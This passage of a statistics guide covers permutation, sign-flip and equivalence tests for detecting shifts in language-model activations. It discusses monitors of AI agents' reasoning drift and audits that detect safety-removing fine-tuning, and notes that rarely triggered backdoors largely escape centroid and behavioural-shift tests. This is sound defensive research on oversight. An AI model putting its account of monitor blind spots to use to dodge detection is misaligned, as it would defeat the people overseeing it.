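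Vasilenko also found that paraphrases of one of the control documents clustered together, and concluded that this is a general property of language models. The main identity document's paraphrases were somewhat closer together than the control's. But this compares only two documents, and the identity document was about four times as long, so mean pooling averaged out more noise. For a claim about identity documents in general, the eight wordings count as one observation. Even if that observation were perfectly separated from seven controls, the p-value couldn't be below 1/8.

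The separation disappeared when Vasilenko used only the last token's activation. At layer 8, the average distances were 0.234 within the identity group and 0.238 between the groups. Shortening the documents to 512 or 256 tokens didn't restore the separation. Vasilenko's explanation is that the last token mainly encodes what comes next, while information about the whole document is spread across many tokens.

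### The smallest possible p-value

The number of labellings limits every permutation test, however large the shift is.

| Independent items in the two groups | Labellings | Smallest p, direction chosen in advance | Smallest p, centroid distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 8 and 7 | 6,435 | 0.00016 | 0.00016 |
| 20 and 20 | about 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 7 × 10⁻¹² | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

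The last column is twice as large for equal groups because swapping the group labels leaves the distance between centroids unchanged. A test of the centroid distance therefore can never be significant at the 5% level with three items per group. With four, the smallest possible p-value is 0.029.

Corrections for multiple tests make this limit stricter. With five items per group and a direction chosen in advance, a Bonferroni correction for 13 or more layers would make a significant result impossible.

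### Running the same prompts through both models

Clustering is especially harmful when all the measurements from a cluster belong to the same group. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect while optimizing power* describes this as a common source of false positives in neuroscience. In a paired design, each prompt instead goes through both models, and the researcher analyses the differences. Along one direction, the average difference over m prompts has variance

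(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2c σ_A σ_B) / m

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances between prompts in the two models, and c is the correlation between the models' values. With equal variances, this is 2σ²(1 − c)/m, so a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance. (Miller derives the same formula, but a worked example in the paper gives a reduction of one third for a correlation of 0.5. The numbers in that example, 1/6 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, also give one half.)

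One of Nadaf's experiments shows how much pairing can matter. It measured, on 75 prompts, how strongly the first step of fine-tuning pushes a model towards harmful answers. One version of the fine-tuning used insecure code, and the other used the same code presented as teaching material. The measurements for the two versions had a correlation of 0.99 across prompts. Their average difference was about 4.3 standard errors with pairing, but would have been about 0.4 without it.

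Here is a small made-up example with six prompts. The values are activations projected onto a direction chosen in advance.

| Prompt | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| 2 | 14 | 16 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| 5 | 19 | 21 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 9 | 3 |

The average difference is 13/6 ≈ 2.2. Its standard error is about 3.3 in an unpaired comparison, because the prompts vary so much, and 0.7 with pairing.

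The sign-flip test gives a p-value without assuming that the differences are Gaussian. Its null hypothesis is that each difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. Six differences have 2⁶ = 64 possible sign patterns. Only two of these give a sum at least as large as the observed 13: the observed pattern and the all-positive pattern, which sums to 15. The one-sided p-value is therefore 2/64 ≈ 0.03, and the two-sided p-value is twice that, about 0.06.

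With more prompts, researchers usually draw random sign patterns instead of listing them all. Nadaf drew 10,000 and counted the real pattern as one more, so no p-value could fall below 1/10,001. Nadaf treats p-values that small as the limit of the test's resolution, not as estimates.

The test also works on whole activations. For each combination of signs, the researcher flips the entire difference vectors of the chosen prompts and recomputes the length of the average difference. Flipping all the signs together doesn't change this length, so the smallest possible p-value with m independent prompts is 2/2^m. That is 0.06 with five prompts and 0.03 with six, so a 5% test needs at least six. Six paraphrases of one prompt would count as a single pair.

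## How is the false-positive rate set and checked?

A permutation test sets the false-positive rate by comparing the observed distance between groups with the distances obtained after shuffling the group labels. If the items are exchangeable, a 5% test raises false alarms at most 5% of the time, for any number of items and dimensions. Thresholds from a formula are less reliable because a few dominant directions can distort them. Both methods produce too many false positives if a researcher searches over many layers without correcting for the number of tests. Even a valid test can detect a harmless difference between two sets of texts.

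### Shuffling the labels

For the 20-against-20 example, the procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the layer, the pooling rule and the distance in advance.
2. Compute T = ‖x̄ − ȳ‖² for the real groups.
3. Put all 40 activations together, deal them at random into two new groups of 20, and recompute T.
4. Repeat step 3 B times, and count the b shuffles whose T is at least as large as the real one.
5. Report the p-value (b + 1)/(B + 1).

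The shuffles take very little computation. T depends only on the dot products between pairs of activations, so a computer can calculate those 40 × 40 numbers once and reuse them in every shuffle, whatever d is.

Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024), in *Randomization Inference*, explain the logic with an experiment from 1935. A colleague of the statistician Ronald Fisher claimed to be able to taste whether milk or tea had been poured into a cup first. Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind. There are 70 ways to choose which four cups had milk first, so someone who was guessing would sort them all correctly with probability 1/70, regardless of how the tea tasted.

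The same argument works for activations. If both groups have the same distribution and the items are independent, the real labelling is one more random deal. The real T is then equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 values, so it lands in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. This argument does not depend on d, m or the shape of the distribution.

The false-positive rate doesn't measure power either. In the example, the permutation test has the correct false-positive rate but detects the shift only 11% of the time. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes gaining some power by adding synthetic data to a small real sample. The combined data can produce a positive result only if the real data alone would be significant at a slightly looser threshold, such as 7% instead of 5%. The false-positive rate therefore can't exceed 7%, however poor the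 synthetic data, and the power can't exceed that of the looser test, about 15% in the example.

Some software reports b/B instead of (b + 1)/(B + 1). This raises the false-positive rate of a 5% test to 5.9% with 100 shuffles, according to a formula in Phipson and Smyth (2010), *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. A bigger problem is that b/B is exactly zero by chance in one of every B + 1 tests. In their example, 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes would give about 30 zeros without any real difference, and no correction for multiple tests could remove them. Testing each of 4,096 coordinates with the same number of shuffles would give about four. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that (b + 1)/(B + 1) is exact if every shuffle produces a different grouping. Repeated groupings make it slightly too large.

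### Why normal thresholds fail

Chen and Qin don't shuffle. They divide their statistic by its estimated standard deviation and report a shift if the result exceeds 1.645, the 95% point of the normal distribution. Whether this works depends on the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d of Σ. For Gaussian activations with no shift, the squared distance between the centroids is distributed as

(2/m) × (λ₁Z₁² + … + λ_dZ_d²)

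where the Z's are independent standard normal variables. If many eigenvalues are of similar size, the sum is close to normal. If one of them dominates, the sum behaves like Z₁², a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom, which has a much longer right tail. A normal threshold then gives the 6.8% false positives that Jiang and Li found for the diagonal test. The error is far worse at stricter levels, as this table for r equally variable directions shows.

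| Effective dimension r | Actual rate at a nominal 5% | Actual rate at a nominal 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 6.7% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 6.0% | 0.4% |
| 4,096 | 5.1% | 0.12% |

The usual correction, named after the statisticians Welch and Satterthwaite, replaces the sum with a multiple of a single chi-square variable that has the same mean and variance. The matching number of degrees of freedom turns out to be r, so the threshold for the squared distance is

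(2/m) × (tr Σ / r) × (95% point of the chi-square distribution with r degrees of freedom)

For r = 10, this is 1.83 times the noise term, compared with 1.74 for the normal threshold. *Two-sample Behrens–Fisher problems for high-dimensional data* (2022) extends the idea to groups with different covariance matrices. It approximates the numerator and denominator of its test statistic by separate chi-square variables, so the threshold comes from an F distribution. In its simulations, this test controlled the false-positive rate better than two existing tests.

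An approximation that matches the mean and variance can still get the tail wrong. In the earlier case, where one outlier coordinate holds 9% of the variance, r is about 120, and a chi-square variable with 120 degrees of freedom is nearly normal. But the outlier supplies 98% of tr(Σ²), so the true distribution is close to a chi-square with one degree of freedom. The corrected threshold would give about 6.4% false positives at a nominal 5%, and about 1.5% at a nominal 0.1%. Researchers should therefore check the share λ₁²/tr(Σ²) as well as r before relying on a formula.

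Wang and Xu (2021), in *An approximate randomization test*, prove that in large samples the null distribution of Chen and Qin's statistic is always a mixture of a normal variable and centred chi-square variables. Estimating the weights would require estimating the covariance eigenvalues, which is hard with few items, so they instead pair up the items within each group and take half the difference of each pair. This cancels the unknown mean, and the centroid of the half-differences has the same covariance as the original centroid. They then repeatedly flip the signs of the half-differences at random, recompute the statistic each time, and compare the original statistic with the recomputed values.

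The table gives false-positive rates from the simulations with 300 dimensions and a target rate of 5%. In the last two columns, each group has a couple of dominant directions, which differ between the groups.

| Threshold from | Equal variances, 8 and 12 items | Equal variances, 32 and 48 | Dominant directions, 8 and 12 | Dominant directions, 32 and 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 5.4% | 5.7% | 10.1% | 7.5% |
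| Chi-square correction | 4.9% | 5.2% | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.9% | 5.1% |
| Sign flips | 5.0% | 5.0% | 9.0% | 5.5% |

No method is reliable in every column. The sign flips have theoretical support for any covariance matrix, but only in large samples. With 8 and 12 items, they did little better than the normal threshold. The ordinary bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data with replacement, never flagged a shift when variances were equal. It treats the sample covariance matrix as the true one, so the inflated tr(S²) makes it greatly overestimate how much the distance varies.

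Wang and Xu also compared 22 normal and 40 tumour samples of colon tissue. The normal approximation gave a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the sign flips gave 0.001, the smallest value possible with 1,000 flips. Both indicate a difference, and the first looks much stronger only because it relies on the normal approximation far out in the tail, where the approximation is least accurate.

### What breaks a permutation test of equal means

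Shuffling tests whether two distributions are identical. Researchers often want to know only whether the means differ, and then unequal covariances can cause false alarms. Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, show that a permutation test of the difference in means has the right rate in large samples only if the groups have equal sizes or equal variances. Along one direction, the difference between two centroids has variance

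σ_X²/m_X + σ_Y²/m_Y

but the shuffled data give approximately

σ_X²/m_Y + σ_Y²/m_X

Shuffling spreads the more variable items over both groups, so the group sizes swap places. If the smaller group is more variable, the shuffled distances are too small.

In high dimensions, a slight difference in variance can make a permutation test for a difference in means give frequent false positives. Suppose a researcher compares 20 new activations with 100 reference activations in 4,096 independent dimensions. The means are equal, but the new activations have a variance of 1.1 instead of 1. The squared distance between the centroids averages 266. When activations are shuffled between the groups, it averages 250 with a standard deviation of less than 6, so the test gives a false positive nearly 90% of the time. With an effective dimension of 50, the rate would be about 10%.

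Equal group sizes remove the mismatch. A researcher who doesn't want to discard reference items can instead use Chen and Qin's statistic in the shuffles. It omits the self-products that made the averages differ, which removes most of the error and lowers the false-positive rate to about 6% in this case. Chung and Romano's more general solution is to studentise, which means dividing the statistic by its estimated standard deviation and recomputing both in every shuffle. The test stays exact if the distributions are identical, and in large samples it has the correct false-positive rate even if only the means are equal. *Prepivoted permutation tests* (2021) suggests shuffling one minus the p-value of a valid large-sample test. For Chen and Qin's test this is equivalent to studentising, because the p-value depends only on the studentised statistic.

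Ritzwoller and colleagues describe a studentised test for vectors, but it multiplies by an inverse covariance matrix, so it fails when d exceeds the number of items. Dividing Chen and Qin's statistic by its standard deviation requires no inverse, but Chung and Romano's theory covers a single parameter, such as one mean, so anyone who studentises a statistic of 20 activations should check the false-positive rate by simulation.

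Shuffling dependent items one by one also causes false alarms. When prompts have repeated answers, the test should shuffle whole prompts, as the previous section explained. *Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) adds the requirement that swapped blocks have the same size and internal dependence. A prompt with four answers can't be swapped with a prompt that has two, so every prompt should have the same number of answers.

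In other designs, the researcher has to shuffle labels within blocks. If a researcher collects two normal and two suspicious prompts on each of ten topics, only prompts on the same topic should swap labels. Each topic has 6 possible labellings, so there are still 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, in total.

Winkler and colleagues show the effect on brain scans of about 500 people, many of them twins or siblings. With free shuffling, cortical thickness or area seemed to be related to height, weight or body mass index in four small regions. None of the four remained significant when the shuffles preserved family structure. In simulations where the items were independent, restricting the shuffles reduced power only slightly.

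Preprocessing can break exchangeability too. Suppose a researcher divides every coordinate by its standard deviation among the 20 reference items and then shuffles all 40 items. The reference items now have a sample variance of exactly 1 in every coordinate. The new items' variance averages 19/17 ≈ 1.12, because dividing by a standard deviation that came out too small inflates it. With 4,096 independent dimensions, the permutation test would report a nonexistent shift about three quarters of the time. Other transformations fitted to one group, such as the principal components discussed earlier, can have the same effect. Fitting them to all 40 items without using the labels avoids the problem, as does refitting them in every shuffle as if they were part of the statistic.

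### A reference centroid and a monitoring window

Monitoring usually compares a large fixed set of trusted items with a smaller window of recent ones. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose this for AI agents at financial institutions. A separate model turns an agent's written reasoning into a vector, and the monitor measures the cosine distance between the centroid of up to 500 or more validated records and the centroid of the latest 100. If nothing has changed, the expected distance is proportional to

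1/N_reference + 1/N_window

which is 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012.

The threshold comes out a third too low if it is set the intuitive way, by repeatedly splitting the 500 records in half and measuring the distance between the halves, because that distance is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation with 128-dimensional vectors, a 5% threshold set this way flagged unchanged agents about 90% of the time.

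The matched bootstrap mimics the real comparison. It draws 500 records with replacement from the validated set, then another 100, and records the distance between the two samples' centroids. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the distances from 1,000 repetitions. In the simulation, all ten unchanged agents stayed below their thresholds, and all seven with an artificial drift exceeded theirs by a factor of at least 3.3. Because these were large drifts in synthetic vectors, the result is better evidence that the threshold is well calibrated than that the test is sensitive.

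The matched bootstrap also needs a large reference set because, like the ordinary bootstrap, it overestimates the variance of the squared distance by a factor of about 1 + r/N_reference. With 500 reference records and r = 50, the factor is 1.1, which is harmless. With 20 reference activations and r = 4,096, the factor is about 200, and the monitor would almost never raise an alarm. A permutation test of the reference items against the window avoids this problem.

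Both methods assume that the window's items are exchangeable with the reference items when nothing is wrong. Narayanan and Nagaraj note that real traffic may violate this assumption, because consecutive records resemble each other, topics drift slowly, and live inputs are more varied than validation data. They suggest resampling blocks of consecutive records as a next step. They also discard the reference centroid whenever the provider updates the model, since the old vectors may no longer be comparable with new ones.

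### Searching over layers and poolings

A researcher who tries three pooling rules on each of 32 layers runs 96 tests. If the tests were independent and each had a false-positive rate of 5%, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁹⁶, or about 99%. Combinations that the researcher tried but left out of the paper also count toward the number of tests.

With 96 tests, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.05/96 ≈ 0.0005 from each. A permutation test needs at least 1,919 shuffles to reach a p-value that small. The correction also relies on the far tail of the distribution, where normal thresholds can be inaccurate. If one direction dominated the variance at every layer, a normal threshold set for a false-positive rate of 0.05% would give a rate of about 1.8%, and 96 independent tests would produce at least one false alarm 82% of the time.

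Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when tests are correlated, as they are for neighbouring layers, because each layer mostly makes a small change to the previous layer's output. The permutation distribution of the maximum accounts for this correlation. For each shuffle, the researcher applies the same shuffled labels to all 96 combinations and keeps only the largest statistic. Any layer whose real statistic exceeds the 95th percentile of these maxima counts as significant. *Non‐parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging* explains that this joint shuffling needs no model of how the tests depend on each other. The method assumes only that the items are exchangeable.

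This helps more when the tests are more correlated. Suppose the shift at the best layer is three standard deviations above the null average. With Bonferroni, the test detects it about 39% of the time. If the 96 tests are so correlated that their maximum behaves like that of 10 independent tests, a threshold based on that maximum raises the detection rate to about 67%.

The statistics must be on a common scale before a researcher takes their maximum. Raw distances are larger at layers with larger activations, so those layers would determine the maximum. Winkler and colleagues therefore require a statistic whose null distribution doesn't depend on unknown variances. A simple alternative is to convert each distance into a p-value, using the shuffles for that layer and pooling rule, and keep the smallest p-value from each shuffle.

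A monitor that checks a new window every hour at the 5% level raises about 36 false alarms a month. Limiting them to one a month requires a false-positive rate of about 0.14% per window. Estimating a threshold that strict takes thousands of bootstrap repetitions and a reference set that represents rare but harmless inputs. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5% over an unlimited period, the levels for successive windows have to add up to no more than 5%, so they soon become too small to be useful.

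Narayanan and Nagaraj accept a limited number of false alarms and vary the response to each one. A distance above the threshold, but no more than 1.5 times it, leads to human review. The agent is taken offline if the distance is larger, or if a smaller exceedance persists for a set number of days. Persistence is weaker evidence of a real shift than it seems, though, because their window always holds the latest 100 records. Two windows taken ten records apart share 90 of them, so an unlucky batch can keep the alarm on until new records replace it.

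### Checking the rate on unshifted data

The most direct check is to run the whole procedure on data with no shift. A researcher takes a large set of ordinary texts, draws two random groups of 20, runs the test, and repeats this 1,000 times. A correct 5% test should reject about 50 times. The standard error of the rejection rate is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points, so 36 to 64 rejections would be consistent with a 5% rate. If the splits reuse the same texts, their results are correlated and the uncertainty is larger.

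In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) measured their drift detector's false-positive rate with 100 simulations per setting and found no clear relationship with batch size. Each estimate had a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so they could easily have missed a rise from 5% to 8%.

Random splits are a good test of formula thresholds, and they reveal coding errors and preprocessing fitted to one group. They can't show whether a permutation test's main assumption, exchangeability, holds for the real groups, because splitting texts at random makes them exchangeable by construction. A permutation test will therefore pass this check even if the texts come in clusters and the real groups would have split along those clusters. Checking the assumption requires artificial groups that arise in the same way as the real ones, for example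 from different prompts, authors or days.

Brain imaging researchers had a long argument about such checks after Eklund and colleagues ran standard tests on scans of people at rest, as if they had been performing a task. According to *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, tests based on the height of a peak in activity had the intended false-positive rate, but tests based on the size of an active region did not when the regions were defined with a low threshold. *Cluster failure revisited* lists several papers that dispute whether resting scans are valid null data, since brains at rest are also active.

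A researcher could also compare ordinary texts that differ in one harmless respect, such as cooking questions with finance questions, short prompts with long ones, or bullet points with prose. A valid test with enough power should reject the null hypothesis in these cases, because the activations do differ. These rejections aren't false positives in the statistical sense, but they show how large a harmless shift can be. If normal and suspicious prompts differ by no more than short and long normal prompts do, a significant p-value is not evidence of suspicious content.

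Text length matters especially with mean pooling, because averages over more tokens are less noisy. Two groups of texts with different lengths can therefore have different covariance matrices even if their means are the same. This makes permutation tests unreliable when the group sizes also differ. The best protection is to match the groups on length, topic and template. If that isn't possible, the researcher can sort the texts into bands of similar length and shuffle labels only within each band.

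For fine-tuning, the corresponding control is a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on harmless data for the same number of steps. Almost any further training shifts the activations, and when the same prompts go through the model before and after training, even a tiny shift can be statistically significant. A shift after training on suspect data is informative only to the extent that it differs in size or direction from the shift in the control.

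## How many samples are needed, and what does a null result mean?

The number of samples needed depends on the smallest shift that matters. The most reliable way to find that number is to add a shift of that size to real activations and count how often the test detects it. A non-significant result is evidence only against shifts that the test would probably have detected. In the 20-against-20 example, those are shifts of about 4.7 standard deviations or more, so a null result is almost no evidence against a shift of 2 standard deviations.

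### Planting a shift

Power formulas rely on assumptions about the covariance matrix that real activations often violate. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, recommend simulation instead for experiments on language models. The researcher generates many data sets with an assumed effect, runs the planned test on each, and counts how often it finds the effect. For activations, real data can replace most of the assumptions:

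1. Choose the smallest shift that would matter, and fix the layer, pooling rule, test and threshold.
2. Collect activations from several hundred independent texts without a shift.
3. Draw two groups of m texts from this pool, with no text in both, and plant the shift in one group.
4. Run the whole test, including any preprocessing and label shuffling, and record whether it reports a shift.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 1,000 times. The share of positive results is the power.
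6. Do the same for other values of m, and for a planted shift of zero, which gives the false-positive rate.

With 1,000 repetitions, an estimated power of 80% has a standard error of at least 1.3 percentage points. Drawing with replacement does not safely make up for a small pool. In the example, a pool of 100 texts would make the squared distance between centroids vary about six times too much, for the same reason that the ordinary bootstrap fails.

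Low power also makes significant results overstate the effect. In the 20-against-20 example, the estimate of ‖δ‖² must exceed about 14.9 to be significant, but the true value is 4. Every significant result therefore estimates the shift's length as at least 3.9 standard deviations, when the true length is 2. Card and colleagues found a similar risk in language benchmarks. One paraphrase-detection test set has 1,725 examples, enough to reliably detect an improvement of about 1.6 percentage points, but claimed improvements on it averaged 0.6 points.

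### Which shift to plant

A good candidate is the shift that a known behaviour produces. A researcher could average the activations separately for 100 honest and 100 dishonest answers, take the difference between the two averages, and shrink it to represent a weaker version of the behaviour.

The estimated difference needs correcting first, because it contains sampling noise in every coordinate. With 100 answers of each kind, a true difference of length 2 in 4,096 independent dimensions would have an estimated length of about √(4 + 82) ≈ 9.3. Planting that vector would give an estimated power of nearly 100% with 20 items per group, when the real power is 11%. Subtracting the noise term and rescaling the vector corrects its length, but its direction will still be mostly noise.

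Researchers can avoid both problems by replacing some texts in one group with real texts that show the behaviour, and replacing fewer to simulate a weaker shift. Unlike adding a fixed vector, this also reproduces any change in the spread of the activations.

Estimating a test's power from shifts in random directions can be misleading. In the earlier case with 40 noisy directions and 4,056 quiet ones, a random direction has about 99% of its squared length in the quiet ones because there are so many of them. With 50 items per group, the ridge test would detect a random shift of length 2 more than 99% of the time, but a shift of the same length along a noisy direction barely more than 5% of the time. For the largest-coordinate test, random shifts can instead understate power, because they are spread over all the coordinates.

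### When only some items shift

If only a share ε of the new items shift by δ, the group's mean shifts by εδ. The sample size a centroid test needs is inversely proportional to the square of this shift, so it grows as 1/ε².

The table gives the number of items needed per group for 80% power when the affected items shift as in the example. The last column gives a lower limit on the number of new items needed for any test with a 5% false-positive rate.

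| Share of new items that shift | Centroid distance | Correct direction, fixed in advance | Lower limit for any test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 112 | 4 | 1 |
| 50% | 450 | 19 | 3 |
| 10% | about 11,000 | 365 | 15 |
| 1% | about 1.1 million | about 32,000 | 156 |

If a fraction ε of new items is shifted, a sample of m new items has probability (1 − ε)^m of containing no shifted items, and no test can detect the shift in such a sample. This sets the lower limit on sample size. A test can approach this limit only if a single shifted item is unmistakable, so for a rare trigger with a large effect, looking for individual extreme items requires far fewer samples than comparing centroids.

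### Unequal groups

There are often many more trusted activations than suspicious ones. With m_X reference items and m_Y new ones, the noise in the squared distance between centroids is proportional to 1/m_X + 1/m_Y. This sum is 2/m when both groups have m items, and it falls to 1/m_Y with unlimited reference items. A larger reference set can therefore at most halve the number of new items needed, from 112 to 56 in the example. With twice as many reference items as new ones, the number is 84, and with ten times as many it is 62.

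Some MMD methods choose their kernel as if the groups were the same size, so researchers discard the extra samples from the larger group. Wei, Jalali and Sutherland (2025), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics*, work out the theory for unequal groups, replacing the common group size with the harmonic mean of the two sizes, 2/(1/m_X + 1/m_Y). They write that an unlimited second sample reduces the variance of the estimate by up to a factor of two. However, their limiting distribution implies that when there is no shift, the standard deviation falls by up to a factor of two and the variance by up to a factor of four.

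They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of about 2,000 similar images. They trained a neural network as the kernel, using 1,000 images from the newer set and 1,000 to 8,000 from the older one. The table shows the test's power on the remaining images.

| Older images per newer image | Power, method for equal groups | Power, method for unequal groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 67% |
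| 2 | 72% | 88% |
| 4 | 75% | 98% |
| 8 | 82% | 99.9% |

The method for equal groups improves only because the kernel has more training images, while the other method also uses the extra images in the test itself. These gains were obtained with about a thousand new images and a trained kernel. With 20 new activations, as in the example, even 100 reference items raise the power of the centroid distance only from 11% to 18%.

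### Power curves from real models

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, measured how detection improves with sample size for token entropy, a one-dimensional measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. They collected 500 answers for each of 80 combinations of a model and a question set, and another model labelled the hallucinations. They then drew between 50 and 10,000 tokens each from the faithful and the hallucinated answers and compared the two samples with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

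Of 3,200 such tests, 65% were significant. This figure averages over eight sample sizes, so it isn't the power at any one of them. Detection rates rose with sample size for most combinations, but some differences were still hard to detect with 10,000 tokens. The median gap was 0.10. To be significant at the 5% level, an observed gap must be at least about 0.27 with 50 tokens per group, 0.14 with 200 and 0.06 with 1,000, so a typical difference becomes detectable at several hundred tokens.

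Those calculations treat tokens as independent. Villani and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.06 between neighbouring tokens and concluded that the false-positive rate is safe. But a correlation measured within each answer doesn't capture differences between whole answers, which can also cause false positives.

*When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) estimates power by drawing subsamples of real model responses to questions about sneakers and boots. For nearly every model, 20 rewordings of the prompt with 5 answers each gave more power than 5 rewordings with 20 answers each, as the formula for effective sample size predicts, although both used 100 answers. Power was low for models that almost always gave the same answer, regardless of the number of answers.

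Neither curve applies to hidden states, where thousands of other coordinates add noise. For the centroid distance in the example, power rises from 11% with 20 items per group to 80% with 112 and over 99% with 200. A real layer's curve will differ, depending on its effective dimension and where the shift lies.

### Why "not significant" is not "no shift"

In the 20-against-20 example, the probability of a null result is 89% if the shift exists and 95% if it doesn't. Suppose a researcher initially considers a shift of this size and no shift equally likely. A null result then lowers the probability of a shift only from 50% to 48%. With 112 items per group, a null result would lower it to 17%.

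*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) tested whether adding worked examples to a prompt improves a model's F1 score. On 200 samples, the improvements for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini were not significant (p = 0.23 and 0.12). The paper calculates that detecting an improvement of 0.04 to 0.05 with 80% power would take about 700 samples, so it doesn't conclude that examples are useless for these models.

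A null result also applies only to what the test measures. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) compares a model's responses using a similarity score, and notes that a null result means no detectable shift in those scores, though the full distributions of responses may still differ. For activations, the choice of pooling can change the result. Vasilenko's identity documents were clearly separate from the controls with mean pooling but not with the last token.

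### Eight p-values of 1.00

Low power can also be wrongly blamed for a null result when the test itself is faulty. In *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Xu (2025) divided the layers of eight models into three segments. They added noise to each segment, measured the effect on the generated text, and compared the total effect with 20 trials that used random boundaries. The permutation tests gave p = 1.00 for all eight models, and Zhang, Dong and Xu attribute this to low power.

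The test had low power. With 20 random trials, the p-value can't fall below 1/21, or 0.048. Zhang and colleagues use a stricter threshold of 0.0083 for their other tests. They recommend 50 or more trials, but reaching that threshold would take at least 119.

Low power doesn't explain p-values of exactly 1.00. A permutation test with no power gives p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Eight independent tests with 20 trials each would all give a p-value of 1.00 about once in 38 billion attempts.

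The reported averages also contradict these p-values. If the test counts random trials with an effect at least as large as the real one, p = 1.00 means that all 20 trials had such an effect. Their average must then be at least as large as the real effect, but it is smaller in five of the eight models. If the test instead counts trials with an effect no larger than the real one, their average cannot exceed the real effect, but it does in the other three models.

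The clearest case is Qwen1.5-14B, with a real effect of 3.058. The 20 random trials averaged 1.312, with a standard deviation of 1.037. At most 5 of 20 numbers with that average and standard deviation can be as high as 3.058, so the one-sided p-value can't exceed 6/21, or 0.29. Even doubled for a two-sided test, it is at most 0.57.

An error in the test is a more likely explanation. For example, if shuffling leaves the statistic unchanged, every shuffled value equals the real one and p is always 1. Planting a large effect in the data would have revealed such an error, because the test would have missed the effect every time.

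Zhang and colleagues also calculated power from the effects they observed and got values from below 5% to about 70%. Card and colleagues advise against this. In a simple z-test, a result at the significance threshold has a calculated power of about 50%, and a non-significant result has less, so every non-significant result seems to come from an underpowered test. The calculation should instead use an effect size that the researcher chose before seeing the results.

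### Evidence that a shift is small

A confidence bound gives the largest shift compatible with the data. If Chen and Qin's estimate of ‖δ‖² in the example is exactly zero, the 95% upper bound on the shift's length is about 3.9 with 20 items per group and 1.7 with 112. With 20 items per group, the bound is tighter along a single direction chosen in advance. If the observed difference along that direction is zero, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.62 to 0.62 standard deviations.

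A bound on a shift's length can still allow a large shift, relative to the standard deviation, in a direction where activations vary little. In the case with 40 noisy directions, a shift of length 2 can be 20 standard deviations in such a direction. The minimum detectable shift has the same limitation. It also describes only the experiment's sensitivity, while a confidence bound also takes the observed result into account.

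The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the shift is at least as large as a chosen margin, so a significant result is evidence that the shift is smaller. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, explain that such a test limits the probability of wrongly declaring two distributions equivalent, which a null result from an ordinary test doesn't do.

The simplest equivalence test, TOST, uses two one-sided tests. Along one direction, the observed difference must lie at least 1.645 standard errors inside the margin on both sides. With 20 items per group, that is 0.52 standard deviations, so the test cannot pass with a margin of 0.5 standard deviations, even if the observed difference is zero. With a margin of 1, the test has 87% power when there is no shift. A margin of 0.5 requires about 69 items per group for 80% power.

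Liu and Gandy also develop equivalence tests for whole distributions, based on MMD. The version with a normal threshold declared equivalence too often when the sample or the margin was small. A bootstrap version controlled this error better but had less power. Neither would be useful in the 20-against-20 example, because their estimate of MMD includes each item's similarity to itself, which makes it about 0.2 even without a shift. The margin would have to be larger than that, but the MMD of the example's shift is only 0.017.

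One proposal is to set the equivalence margin at the smallest effect that a test can detect with a chosen power. This makes the margin larger when the sample is smaller, so a very small sample could show "equivalence" within a margin that includes serious shifts. It is safer to base the margin on the size of shift that matters.

The null hypothesis of a tolerance test is that the shift is no larger than a chosen tolerance, so a significant result shows that the shift exceeds it. A null result doesn't show that the shift is within the tolerance, which would require an equivalence test.

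*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a tolerance test to compare scores, such as toxicity, for two models' responses to the same prompts. A small neural network learns from earlier prompts to tell the two sets of scores apart, then bets on the scores for the next prompts. The betting starts with one unit of money, and the test reports a shift if the total reaches 20. If the shift is within the tolerance, the probability that the test ever reports one is at most 5%, however often the researcher checks, so the researcher doesn't have to fix the sample size in advance.

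Richter and colleagues set the tolerance using harmless changes, such as different sampling settings for the same model. A researcher could do the same for activations. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to remove its safety training and ran a version of the test with zero tolerance. The test detected even the least changed versions in almost 80% of runs with up to 2,000 samples, and its false-positive rate stayed below 5%. They note that the test isn't designed for isolated changes such as backdoors. Ordinary prompts rarely trigger a backdoor, so ε is close to zero.

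### What to report

A report of a test for an activation shift should state:

- the models, layer, pooling rule and distance, and how many other combinations the researcher tried;
- the number of independent texts, prompts or training runs in each group, and the population they represent;
- how the researcher matched the groups on length, topic and format;
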